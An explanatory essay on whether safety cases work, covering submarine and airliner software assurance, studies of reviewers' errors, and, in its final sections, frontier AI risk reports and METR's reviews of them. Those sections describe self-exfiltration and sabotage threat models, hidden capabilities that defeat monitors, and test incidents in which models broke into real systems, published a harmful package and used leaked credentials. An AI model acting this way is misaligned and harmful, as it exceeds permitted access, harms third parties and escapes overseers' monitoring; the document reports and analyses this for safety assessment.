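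Britain later added safety cases to a similar fleet. Brookes (2007), in *Putting the Safety Case to Work*, describes how the Royal Navy and its contractors wrote them for nuclear submarines already in service, some about 30 years old. Until the 1990s, submarine safety had relied mostly on robust design, quality control, skilled crews and experience. Brookes said that writing the safety cases had not revealed dramatic new hazards, but had raised the standard of hazard management and made scattered records easier to find.

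Brookes worked on the project and had reason to present it well, which makes the first answer more credible than the second. If a mature programme has already found the major hazards, writing a safety case afterwards will uncover little. By contrast, the safety case for the new Astute class could influence the design down to individual components, according to Brookes.

Australia is acquiring American Virginia-class submarines, which may make a closer comparison possible. Robb (2025), in *Perspective on the application of the Safety Case regime*, expects assurance cases to play a critical role in showing that Australia manages the submarines' risks. The Australian navy would then operate the same class with assurance cases that the US Navy operates without them. Losses would be far too rare to compare, but researchers could count the defects and hazards that each navy finds.

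### How DO-178 sets requirements for airliner software

Aircraft makers first analyse what could go wrong with the whole aircraft, then use the results to set requirements for each computer system. The DO-178 guidelines help them show that the software meets those requirements. RTCA, an advisory body that develops guidelines by consensus among aviation specialists, issued the first version in 1982. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the guidelines as one way to comply with its rules.

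The number of objectives that the developer must meet depends on the damage a software failure could do. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the figures for DO-178B, the version of 1992:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
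| B | Hazardous: greatly reduces safety margins | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | No figure | 28 |
| E | None | No figure | None |

The objectives include reviews, tests and the tracing of each requirement to the code. People independent of the developers must carry out some of them. The current version, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical software.

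The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple budget. Suppose an airliner type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 ways for disaster to happen. To expect no more than about one disaster in the life of the whole fleet, each failure's rate must be at most

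1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in 1 billion per hour.

Nobody can test a computer for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so the guidelines' objectives concern the software's correctness rather than its failure rate. Meeting more objectives gives more evidence that the software is correct, but the guidelines do not explain why that evidence should imply a particular failure rate, which Rushby calls a conundrum.

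### A record nobody can fully explain

Daniels reported in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. Rushby reported the same record but noted that software had contributed to lesser accidents. In one incident, a failed sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

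The record is impressive, but it leaves out incidents in which software correctly followed a dangerous requirement. Daniels found that most incidents in a compendium of computer-related events were of this kind. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, for example, the software did what its designers had specified, but they had not foreseen the circumstances of that landing. DO-178 takes the system's requirements as given, so software can comply with it and still follow a dangerous requirement.

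Even a perfect record proves less about the future than one might expect. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, considers the A320 family after 100 million flight hours without a catastrophic software failure. If one starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a standard statistical rule gives the chance of surviving another *m* hours after *n* failure-free hours as

*P* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*).

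For another 100 million hours the chance is 50%. For a billion hours, Rushby's rough figure for the rest of the fleet's life, it is about 9%. Confidence in the fleet therefore has to come partly from how the developers built and checked the software. Rushby suggests that careful checking makes it likely that the software contains no dangerous faults, in which case flying longer adds no risk from them.

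It is not clear which parts of the checking matter. Rushby wrote in 2015 that the methods were undeniably effective but that "we do not really know why". He had earlier listed several possible reasons besides the guidelines: thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design, and a small number of experienced manufacturers. If those factors explain most of the safety record, another industry could adopt all 71 objectives and get much worse results.

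The few direct measurements are inconclusive. Daniels cites an analysis of military transport software that found no significant difference in the rate of coding anomalies between Levels A and B. This is weak evidence about the guidelines as a whole, because the two levels differ only in one objective out of 66 and in how strict their rules on independence are. Comparing Levels A and D would be a stronger test.

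Daniels proposed an experiment along those lines. One team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. The experiment would measure defects, not accidents, but it might show which objectives companies could safely drop. Daniels worried that a company cutting costs might otherwise drop the objective that mattered.

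### The unstated argument in DO-178C

The committees that wrote the guidelines presumably had reasons for thinking their objectives were sufficient, but they did not record those reasons as an argument. Michael Holloway of NASA has been reconstructing that argument for DO-178C. Rushby did the same for one section, also with NASA funding. Part of his work appeared in *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* (Rushby, Xu and colleagues, 2015), which he wrote with Boeing co-authors.

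The section covers the step at which developers turn a system's requirements into more detailed requirements for its software. Rushby takes the section's unstated claim to be that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. To do so, they must include everything the system needs and add nothing else. Two of the section's seven objectives seem to support these conditions directly, namely that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and that developers can trace one set to the other.

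Rushby reads the other five objectives mainly as reasons for greater confidence. For example, requirements that are precise enough to verify are also easier to compare with the original ones. Another objective is to check that the computer can run what the requirements describe. Rushby recalls a Space Shuttle project in which engineers spent months on a new method for selecting thrusters before discovering that the Shuttle's old computers were too slow for it.

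The reconstruction exposed an ambiguity in the tracing objective. Its title suggests working back from each software requirement to its source, which would reveal unwanted additions, but the explanatory text suggests working forward from the system requirements, which would reveal omissions but not additions. Many experts had already reviewed the document, yet Rushby noticed the problem only when he tried to fit the objective into an argument. This is a small example of the main benefit that supporters claim for safety cases, which is that constructing the argument exposes such problems.

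An explicit argument would also help when a company wants to replace a method. At Level A, developers must derive tests from the requirements and show that these tests exercise the code's decisions thoroughly. Rushby identifies three possible purposes for this requirement: to test the code, to force developers to write detailed requirements, and to reveal code that no requirement calls for. A new technique might serve the first purpose but not the other two, without anyone noticing. DO-178C now suggests an assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method, which lacks the track record of the established ones.

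If the guidelines contain a sound but unstated argument, the airliner industry has in effect worked out one safety argument collectively and reused it for decades, so its software is not a pure example of safety without safety cases. That approach suits products that change slowly, and it avoids the problem Rushby worries about, which is that one-off safety cases may have too few critical readers.

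### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A software function called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The software did what Boeing's requirements specified, so the crashes were a failure of the certification process around the software rather than coding errors. That process did not require an explicit safety case for the whole aircraft.

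Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the sensor fault. In the real emergencies, that fault also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once.

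An explicit argument might have exposed that assumption, though this is conjecture. The argument would have needed a step such as "if the sensor fails and MCAS activates, the crew will respond correctly within seconds". A reviewer looking for objections could have asked what else the crew would see and hear when the sensor failed and whether anyone had tested pilots under those conditions, and accurate answers would have undermined the rating.

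But Boeing's safety analysis already relied on the assumption, and the company and the FAA accepted the result. The same engineers and reviewers could have accepted the assumption in a safety case, just as officials accepted the "Tolerable" rating for the Nimrod's hot duct. An existing rule might also have been enough without a safety case. American regulations do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so if a reviewer had insisted on rating the hazard as catastrophic, Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

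## Studies of how people write and review safety arguments

A safety case can do little to prevent an accident unless its writers notice hazards or its reviewers notice bad arguments. Both happen within days or weeks, often enough to count, so researchers could study them without waiting for a crash. They cannot rerun the certification of the 737 MAX to see whether an explicit argument would have exposed Boeing's assumption about pilots, but they could test similar questions on engineers. Such studies can show whether the steps meant to prevent accidents work, but not whether accidents become less common.

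### What engineers report about their own safety cases

The main attempt to find out whether the method works is a study for NASA. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, reviewed the literature and interviewed people about their experience. The same team had already described twelve uses of assurance cases in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015). From the literature and interviews they drew seven claims, which Habli and colleagues list. According to these claims, assurance cases:

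- are successful where they are suitable;
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
- allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did;
- organise information more effectively than conventional methods;
- address modern certification challenges;
- offer an efficient path to certification;
- provide a practical, robust way to establish due diligence.

None of the seven is an explicit claim that accidents become less frequent. The claim about due diligence is about whether a company can show that it took proper care, and a well-presented paper safety case might do that without making anything safer. "Successful where suitable" could cover accidents, but it is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can explain any failure by saying the method did not suit the system.

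Interviews cannot settle the more specific claims either, because engineers never see the same project go ahead without its safety case. People who have spent months on a document also have reason to think it was worthwhile. Habli and colleagues add that the literature behind the seven claims contains very little systematic empirical work, and that reports of large projects with safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on in-depth interviews with nine practitioners and has the same limits.

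Interviews work better for questions about events the respondent saw. For example, an engineer can say whether anyone changed the design because of the safety case, and a researcher can then check the drawings.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, turned the broad claims into narrower ones that share a template: a given form of argument gives a given person more of a specific benefit than a stated alternative does. One such claim could be that a diagram of the argument helps an assessor find more gaps in the evidence than a prose report does. A researcher could test that in a short experiment with two groups of assessors.

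Habli and colleagues consider these hypotheses useful but object that they don't form a single account. The template also leaves out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument. They want researchers to develop "process theories", which explain step by step how writing a safety case changes what engineers do. A finding could then refine the theory, for example by showing that safety cases help only when their writers expect a regulator to review them rigorously.

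They also want rival theories, including some that are unfavourable to safety cases. One obvious theory is that writing an argument forces engineers to understand their system, so teams that write one should find more hazards than teams that do not. Another is that it directs engineers' attention to whatever supports the conclusion, so those teams should find fewer.

Habli and colleagues outline an example study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed table of hazards and with the records that the DO-178C guidelines require. Researchers would first assess how well engineers understood and controlled the ways software could contribute to a hazard, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. They reason that familiar problems need less argument than new ones, so a clearer argument might make very little difference for wheel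 brakes on an ordinary piloted airliner but reduce such events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself.

They warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without this kind of evidence. Over two decades, researchers have produced new notations, software tools and formal logics for safety cases, but little theory about why the documents should work. Companies that adopt these changes untested could make their practice worse.

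Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. A company that dropped safety cases for lack of evidence would therefore probably replace them with something equally untested.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

For safety cases to work through review, reviewers have to recognise bad arguments. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found eight safety arguments in the public domain and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked faulty reasoning, then met to agree which of their comments identified real fallacies.

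Two of the safety cases came from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study for treating Europe's airspace as a single system. The third covered a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
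| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fault was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, the vertical separation case included a claim that there was direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. It gave four reasons, but three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, and those specifications could have been wrong.

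A fault in the airspace case could have had more serious consequences. Both reviewers noticed that the writers had argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region.

Fifteen of the 29 fallacies in the vertical separation document were the same weak inference repeated, so it had only about 15 distinct faults. Both EUROCONTROL documents were preliminary, and the researchers assessed only the reasoning. A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor, and the study does not show that accidents are more common where arguments contain more fallacies.

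The disagreement between the reviewers is more informative than the totals. Much of the difference on the vertical separation document arose because Reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. But each reviewer also marked two passages in that document as ambiguous, with no overlap.

The airspace results allow a rough estimate of how much both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Applied to fallacies, the same method gives

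total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ (found by both) = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

The two reviewers found 14 fallacies between them, so about six would remain undetected. On this estimate, neither reviewer caught more than half of the fallacies. The method assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. Some were probably more obvious than others, which would make the true total higher. Four shared findings are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives some support to Rushby's advice to use several reviewers.

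Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies to help reviewers, and planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for bad arguments with or without the list. If the researchers planted the fallacies themselves, and so knew the correct answers, such a trial would also show how many fallacies people catch unaided.

Software is unlikely to replace human reviewers of safety arguments. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true or what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a program is given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river.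 None of the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly an error of logical form, so a proof checker alone would probably have caught none of them.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

A reviewer who finds no fatal flaw still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate this, in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into a figure for confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed some inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. For nine techniques, they found a case where the result was implausible. The other three had no worked example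 suitable for the test.

One of the nine, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a network of linked probabilities. In the inventors' example, an analyst argues that a system is safe because two hazards have gone, and is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only that figure:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
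|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The three results lie on a straight line. If *c* is the confidence that the list is complete, from 0 to 1, then

confidence in safety ≈ 86.4% + 3.6% × *c*.

The completeness of the hazard list can therefore change the answer by at most 3.6 percentage points. An analyst almost certain that the list had gaps would still report 86% confidence that the system was safe. That is implausible, because eliminating two hazards provides little evidence about unlisted ones.

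Graydon and Holloway found a different weakness when they applied a technique by Ayoub and colleagues to an imaginary system with 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence, the whole system's score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then combined 19 of the well-controlled hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. A company could therefore raise its score by splitting its well-controlled hazards into more entries.

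Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may be accurate in most cases even if it fails in extreme ones, but say that only experiments or historical studies could show this. They found just two attempts at empirical support among the 12 techniques.

In one of them, by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion twice with the same assessments of the premises, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The formula's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much (0.7 to 1.1 points), but the experimenters had used these students' answers to set it up, which made a good match more likely. They also measured agreement with students, who may have been wrong. The students' inconsistency is the more useful finding, because if professional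 assessors vary as much, an assessor could accept a safety case and later reject the same one.

The other attempt was a survey of 21 safety experts, who watched a presentation about a technique. Thirteen agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway object that survey respondents sometimes feel compelled to give answers they think support the researchers' hypothesis. They also object that nobody has shown that experts can judge a technique's accuracy without data. This second objection applies equally to the surveys of managers, inspectors and railway companies that official reviews of safety cases have relied on.

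Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests. First, different analysts should get similar results from the same argument. Second, different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system should give similar results. Third, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. The first test is necessary but not sufficient, since a technique that always gave the answer "medium" would pass it.

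Few engineers seem eager to rely on such calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they judge confidence in an assurance case. The practitioners most often used peer review, checklists and the search for defeaters (reasons why the argument might be wrong), and had concerns about numerical methods. Their caution is reasonable given the counterexamples, but it leaves them dependent on human reviewers, and reviewers in the fallacy study missed many of the problems that other reviewers found.

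### Does arguing for safety make people miss hazards?

Leveson objects to safety cases because of confirmation bias as well as careless reviewing. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe may interpret doubtful test results generously and stop searching once the argument seems complete. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

If Leveson is right, even a skilled and honest writer can produce an unreliable safety case, and a reviewer can only partly correct it. The reviewer reads an argument built from evidence the writer selected, and may never learn that a relevant test wasn't run.

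Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases for assuming that companies always write them at the end of a project, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible concern. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that a company that treats the safety case as paperwork is likely to write it after the design is finished, when the writers are also prone to this bias. Any hazard they find at that stage will be expensive to fix, which gives them another reason not to look. The Nimrod's safety case was an extreme example, written more than 30 years after the design. The bias may be weaker when engineers write the safety case while the system is still cheap to change.

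There is little direct evidence about safety cases. Hobbs ran an experiment on a related question, whether the notation engineers use influences the structure of their argument. A difference in structure would not by itself show that anyone had overlooked a hazard. The fallacy study by Greenwell and colleagues cannot measure the bias either. They left wishful thinking off their list because writers are very unlikely to state it explicitly in an argument. A biased writer can also avoid any visible fallacy by omitting the awkward evidence.

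BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical devices, is also wary of the Goal Structuring Notation, which many companies use to diagram their claims and the evidence for them. The company points out that an analyst using the notation sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, and that the notation has few ways to express doubt. To deal with doubt, BlackBerry QNX has traditionally prepared two assurance case arguments. Researchers could test whether teams that prepare two arguments miss fewer hazards than teams that prepare one.

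Other proposed remedies need the same kind of test. Ayoub and colleagues ask reviewers to rate separately how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, so that reviewers have to think about its weaknesses. Ayoub and colleagues wrote that preliminary experience had shown less confirmation bias, but they reported no experiment. A more thorough remedy is a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe, which the writers must then rebut. It follows Leveson's advice closely and would be straightforward to test, but it could become a formality if the same people write both arguments and already know which conclusion they must reach.

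### Would a language model do the work better?

Companies may soon have to decide whether people should write safety cases. Bloomfield (2025), in a talk prepared with Rushby, asked whether AI would do better than the engineers who now struggle to write them. The struggle may help engineers produce good safety cases by forcing them to understand the system, or they may produce good ones despite it. They may also struggle and still produce bad ones. Bloomfield expects that engineers will at first have to justify using AI for this work, and later will need a reason to do it without AI.

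If engineers come to understand their system by struggling to write the safety case, a language model could write a better document but leave them knowing less about the system. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest, about automation in general, that manual work on safety cases may be what prompts engineers to understand the system better, though researchers often treat it as a weakness. If the benefit comes mainly from review, however, automatic drafting should do little harm, and using a model to look for flaws in the argument might help. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test what the engineers knew afterwards as well as compare the finished documents.

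### A trial with planted hazards

One experiment could test most of these ideas. Researchers would take a realistic design, such as a small chemical plant, and add hazards that they could later check for. A good example, based on the imaginary gas platform described earlier, would be a maintenance job that requires the crew both to switch off the gas detectors and to prop open the blast door. Neither step looks disastrous alone, so a team would have to consider how they combine to notice the hazard.

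Every team would receive the same drawings, test results and time, perhaps two days. A random draw would decide whether each team wrote an explicit safety argument or worked through a good hazard checklist. All teams would then use the same form to list the hazards they had found, so that the graders could not tell which method a team had used. The form should have a limited number of lines. Otherwise a team could score well by listing every conceivable danger, which would not help a manager decide what to fix.

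Suppose that 60% of the teams writing an argument find a particular hazard, compared with 40% of those using the checklist. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of teams needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95.

With three people in a team, the trial would need 570 participants. That would be difficult to arrange with professional engineers, but planting several hazards in the same design would reduce the number. If there are *k* hazards and the researchers compare the average share found, each group needs about

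95 × [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] ÷ *k*

teams, where *r* measures how far a team that finds one hazard tends to find the others too. With ten hazards and *r* = 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure), 27 teams per group would be enough, or 162 people in all. That is about five times as many as in the student experiment on confidence. A pilot could estimate *r* before the researchers committed themselves to the full trial.

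Further groups could test the proposed remedies, one by writing a countercase and another by starting from an argument drafted by a language model. The researchers could repeat the trial with a familiar design and a novel one to see whether explicit arguments help mainly with new technology. They would have to choose the checklist carefully, because a poor one would make the safety argument look better than it is, and one that happened to name all the planted hazards would make it look useless.

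New reviewers would then read the finished documents, look for remaining hazards, and say how confident they were that the design was safe. If they trusted the explicit arguments more than the checklists even where the writers had missed just as many hazards, the arguments would be giving them false confidence. The same data would show how many more hazards a second or third reviewer finds.

A favourable result would not by itself show that safety cases prevent accidents. Finding a hazard helps only if somebody removes it, and the hospital teams that wrote safety cases often could not. If a company fixed every hazard its engineers found, raising the share found from 40% to 60% would cut the share left in the design by a third, from 60% to 40%. If it fixed only half of them, the share left would fall by an eighth, from 80% to 70%.

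The participants would also have no deadline, no product to sell and no manager who wanted a particular answer. Those pressures could make confirmation bias much stronger in a real company, so a trial that found no bias would not rule it out there. A regulator with the power to refuse approval might instead make writers more careful. Two days is too short to show whether anyone would maintain the gas detectors ten years later. The researchers can plant only hazards they have thought of, so the trial could not measure how well either method finds hazards that nobody has yet imagined.

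## The first safety arguments about frontier AI and their outside reviews

Developers of frontier AI began publishing safety arguments before anyone had run a trial of that kind. When Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, they conceded that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. They added that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, and the offshore and railway reviews had relied on it too.

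The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models. In 2024 it also began a research programme on how developers could write safety cases for them. That work does not provide the missing evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

### Which documents are safety cases

Several companies already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and list the precautions to take once a model crosses them. Buhl and colleagues distinguish these from safety cases, which also have to justify the thresholds, because a company can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if it set the thresholds too high. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (an "inability argument").

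Anthropic published an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the Claude models deployed that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a broader *Risk Report* (2026), which it planned to update every three to six months.

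METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has reviewed all or part of each of these reports. It also wrote its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The table compares these documents with a full safety case.

| Document | Contents | How it compares with a safety case |
|---|---|---|
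| Safety framework | Rules for all of a company's frontier models | A plan, with no argument about a particular model |
| System card | Test results and observed behaviour of a new model | Mostly evidence |
| Anthropic's risk reports, on misalignment | Linked claims, evidence and limitations | Close, but argues for a rating of the risk instead of showing that the risk is below a stated limit |
| Anthropic's risk reports, on other dangers | Evidence and reasoning about each danger | A looser argument |
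| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | An outsider's view of four companies | An independent assessment, not the duty holder's own argument |

None of these documents belongs to a safety case regime, because a company doesn't need a regulator to accept them before it uses or releases a model.

### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most developed argument. It covers misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model's internal reasoning pushes it towards actions that a fully informed person would find unethical or contrary to what its developer intended. The assessment describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when the most capable models were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that only Anthropic's staff used.

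Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim commentary. They include a model subtly sabotaging safety research and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic's argument covers deliberate harm and excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes".

It then divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

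risk = (chance that it exists) × (harm if it exists) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop).

The total risk is the sum of the three. Seven claims support Anthropic's estimate that the sum is small:

| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions | A model that recognises a test may behave differently |
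| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Bad behaviour so far served an assigned task or was not systematic | A model can do great harm while pursuing an assigned task |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with harmful training, a study of the actual training, and audits | The audits may miss it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience with earlier models | Tests may never create the dangerous situation |
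| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, isolated test environments, code review and protection of the model's files | Safeguards work only if staff set them up correctly |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Partly Claim 1 | Whatever hid the problem from auditors may also hide it from monitors |
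| 7. Anthropic has considered the important threats | The eight pathways | Something not on the list may happen |

An eighth claim covers misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, a risk that Anthropic also rates as low.

Anthropic concluded that these claims implied a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change from February's "very low" rating. Anthropic also listed several ways the argument could be wrong, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or that context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find. It included a review of the argument by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer of its own safety.

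The claims depend heavily on one another. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and safeguards would fail to stop 10% of the resulting harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. If models can hide what they are doing, however, both audits and monitors become less reliable. The chance of a flaw might then be 10% and the unstopped share 80%, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 40 times as much. With a one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is wrong, the overall figure is

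0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0098,

about five times the original estimate. More than four-fifths of the risk would come from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic itself acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

### METR's reviews

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

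The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

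METR therefore accepted the conclusion but only part of the argument. The part it accepted resembles the inability argument that Buhl and colleagues had proposed, which weakens as models become more capable. Future reports would have to rely more on claims about good training and reliable monitoring, which METR found the least convincing. The public cannot fully check METR's criticism of the monitoring, because the examples behind it remain confidential.

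METR (2026) had similarly written that the evidence in the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. A staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

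The third verdict came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for such research in the August report itself. A revision may make a threshold more accurate, but outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to a limit that changes as its models approach it.

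METR had much better access for the November review. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

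In all three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but found problems in Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Such criticism is useful, and much better than the work of the Nimrod's independent adviser, which signed reports its staff had not read. But METR has not yet rejected Anthropic's main conclusion in any review, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would withdraw a model if METR did.

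### Incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It later published a detailed assessment. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

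The hazard was partly foreseeable from Anthropic's earlier documents. The report on Opus 4.6 had mentioned unauthorised emails and aggressive attempts to acquire login tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. System cards had described other reckless behaviour, such as a model searching a computer for user credentials. But Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal anything this severe. The company had never tested a model in an exercise with both no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

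The incidents are stronger evidence against the claims about monitoring. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, states that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed to him happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the August report, arguing that Anthropic relied on its ability to notice misbehaviour but had not noticed that about 141,000 test runs had unintended internet access.

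In a fourth, earlier incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not find out until August. On 11 February, it published its report rating the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The break-in shows that Anthropic lacked relevant evidence when it made that rating and that writing the report did not uncover it. It does not refute the rating, which concerned contributions to a catastrophe and a later version of the model.

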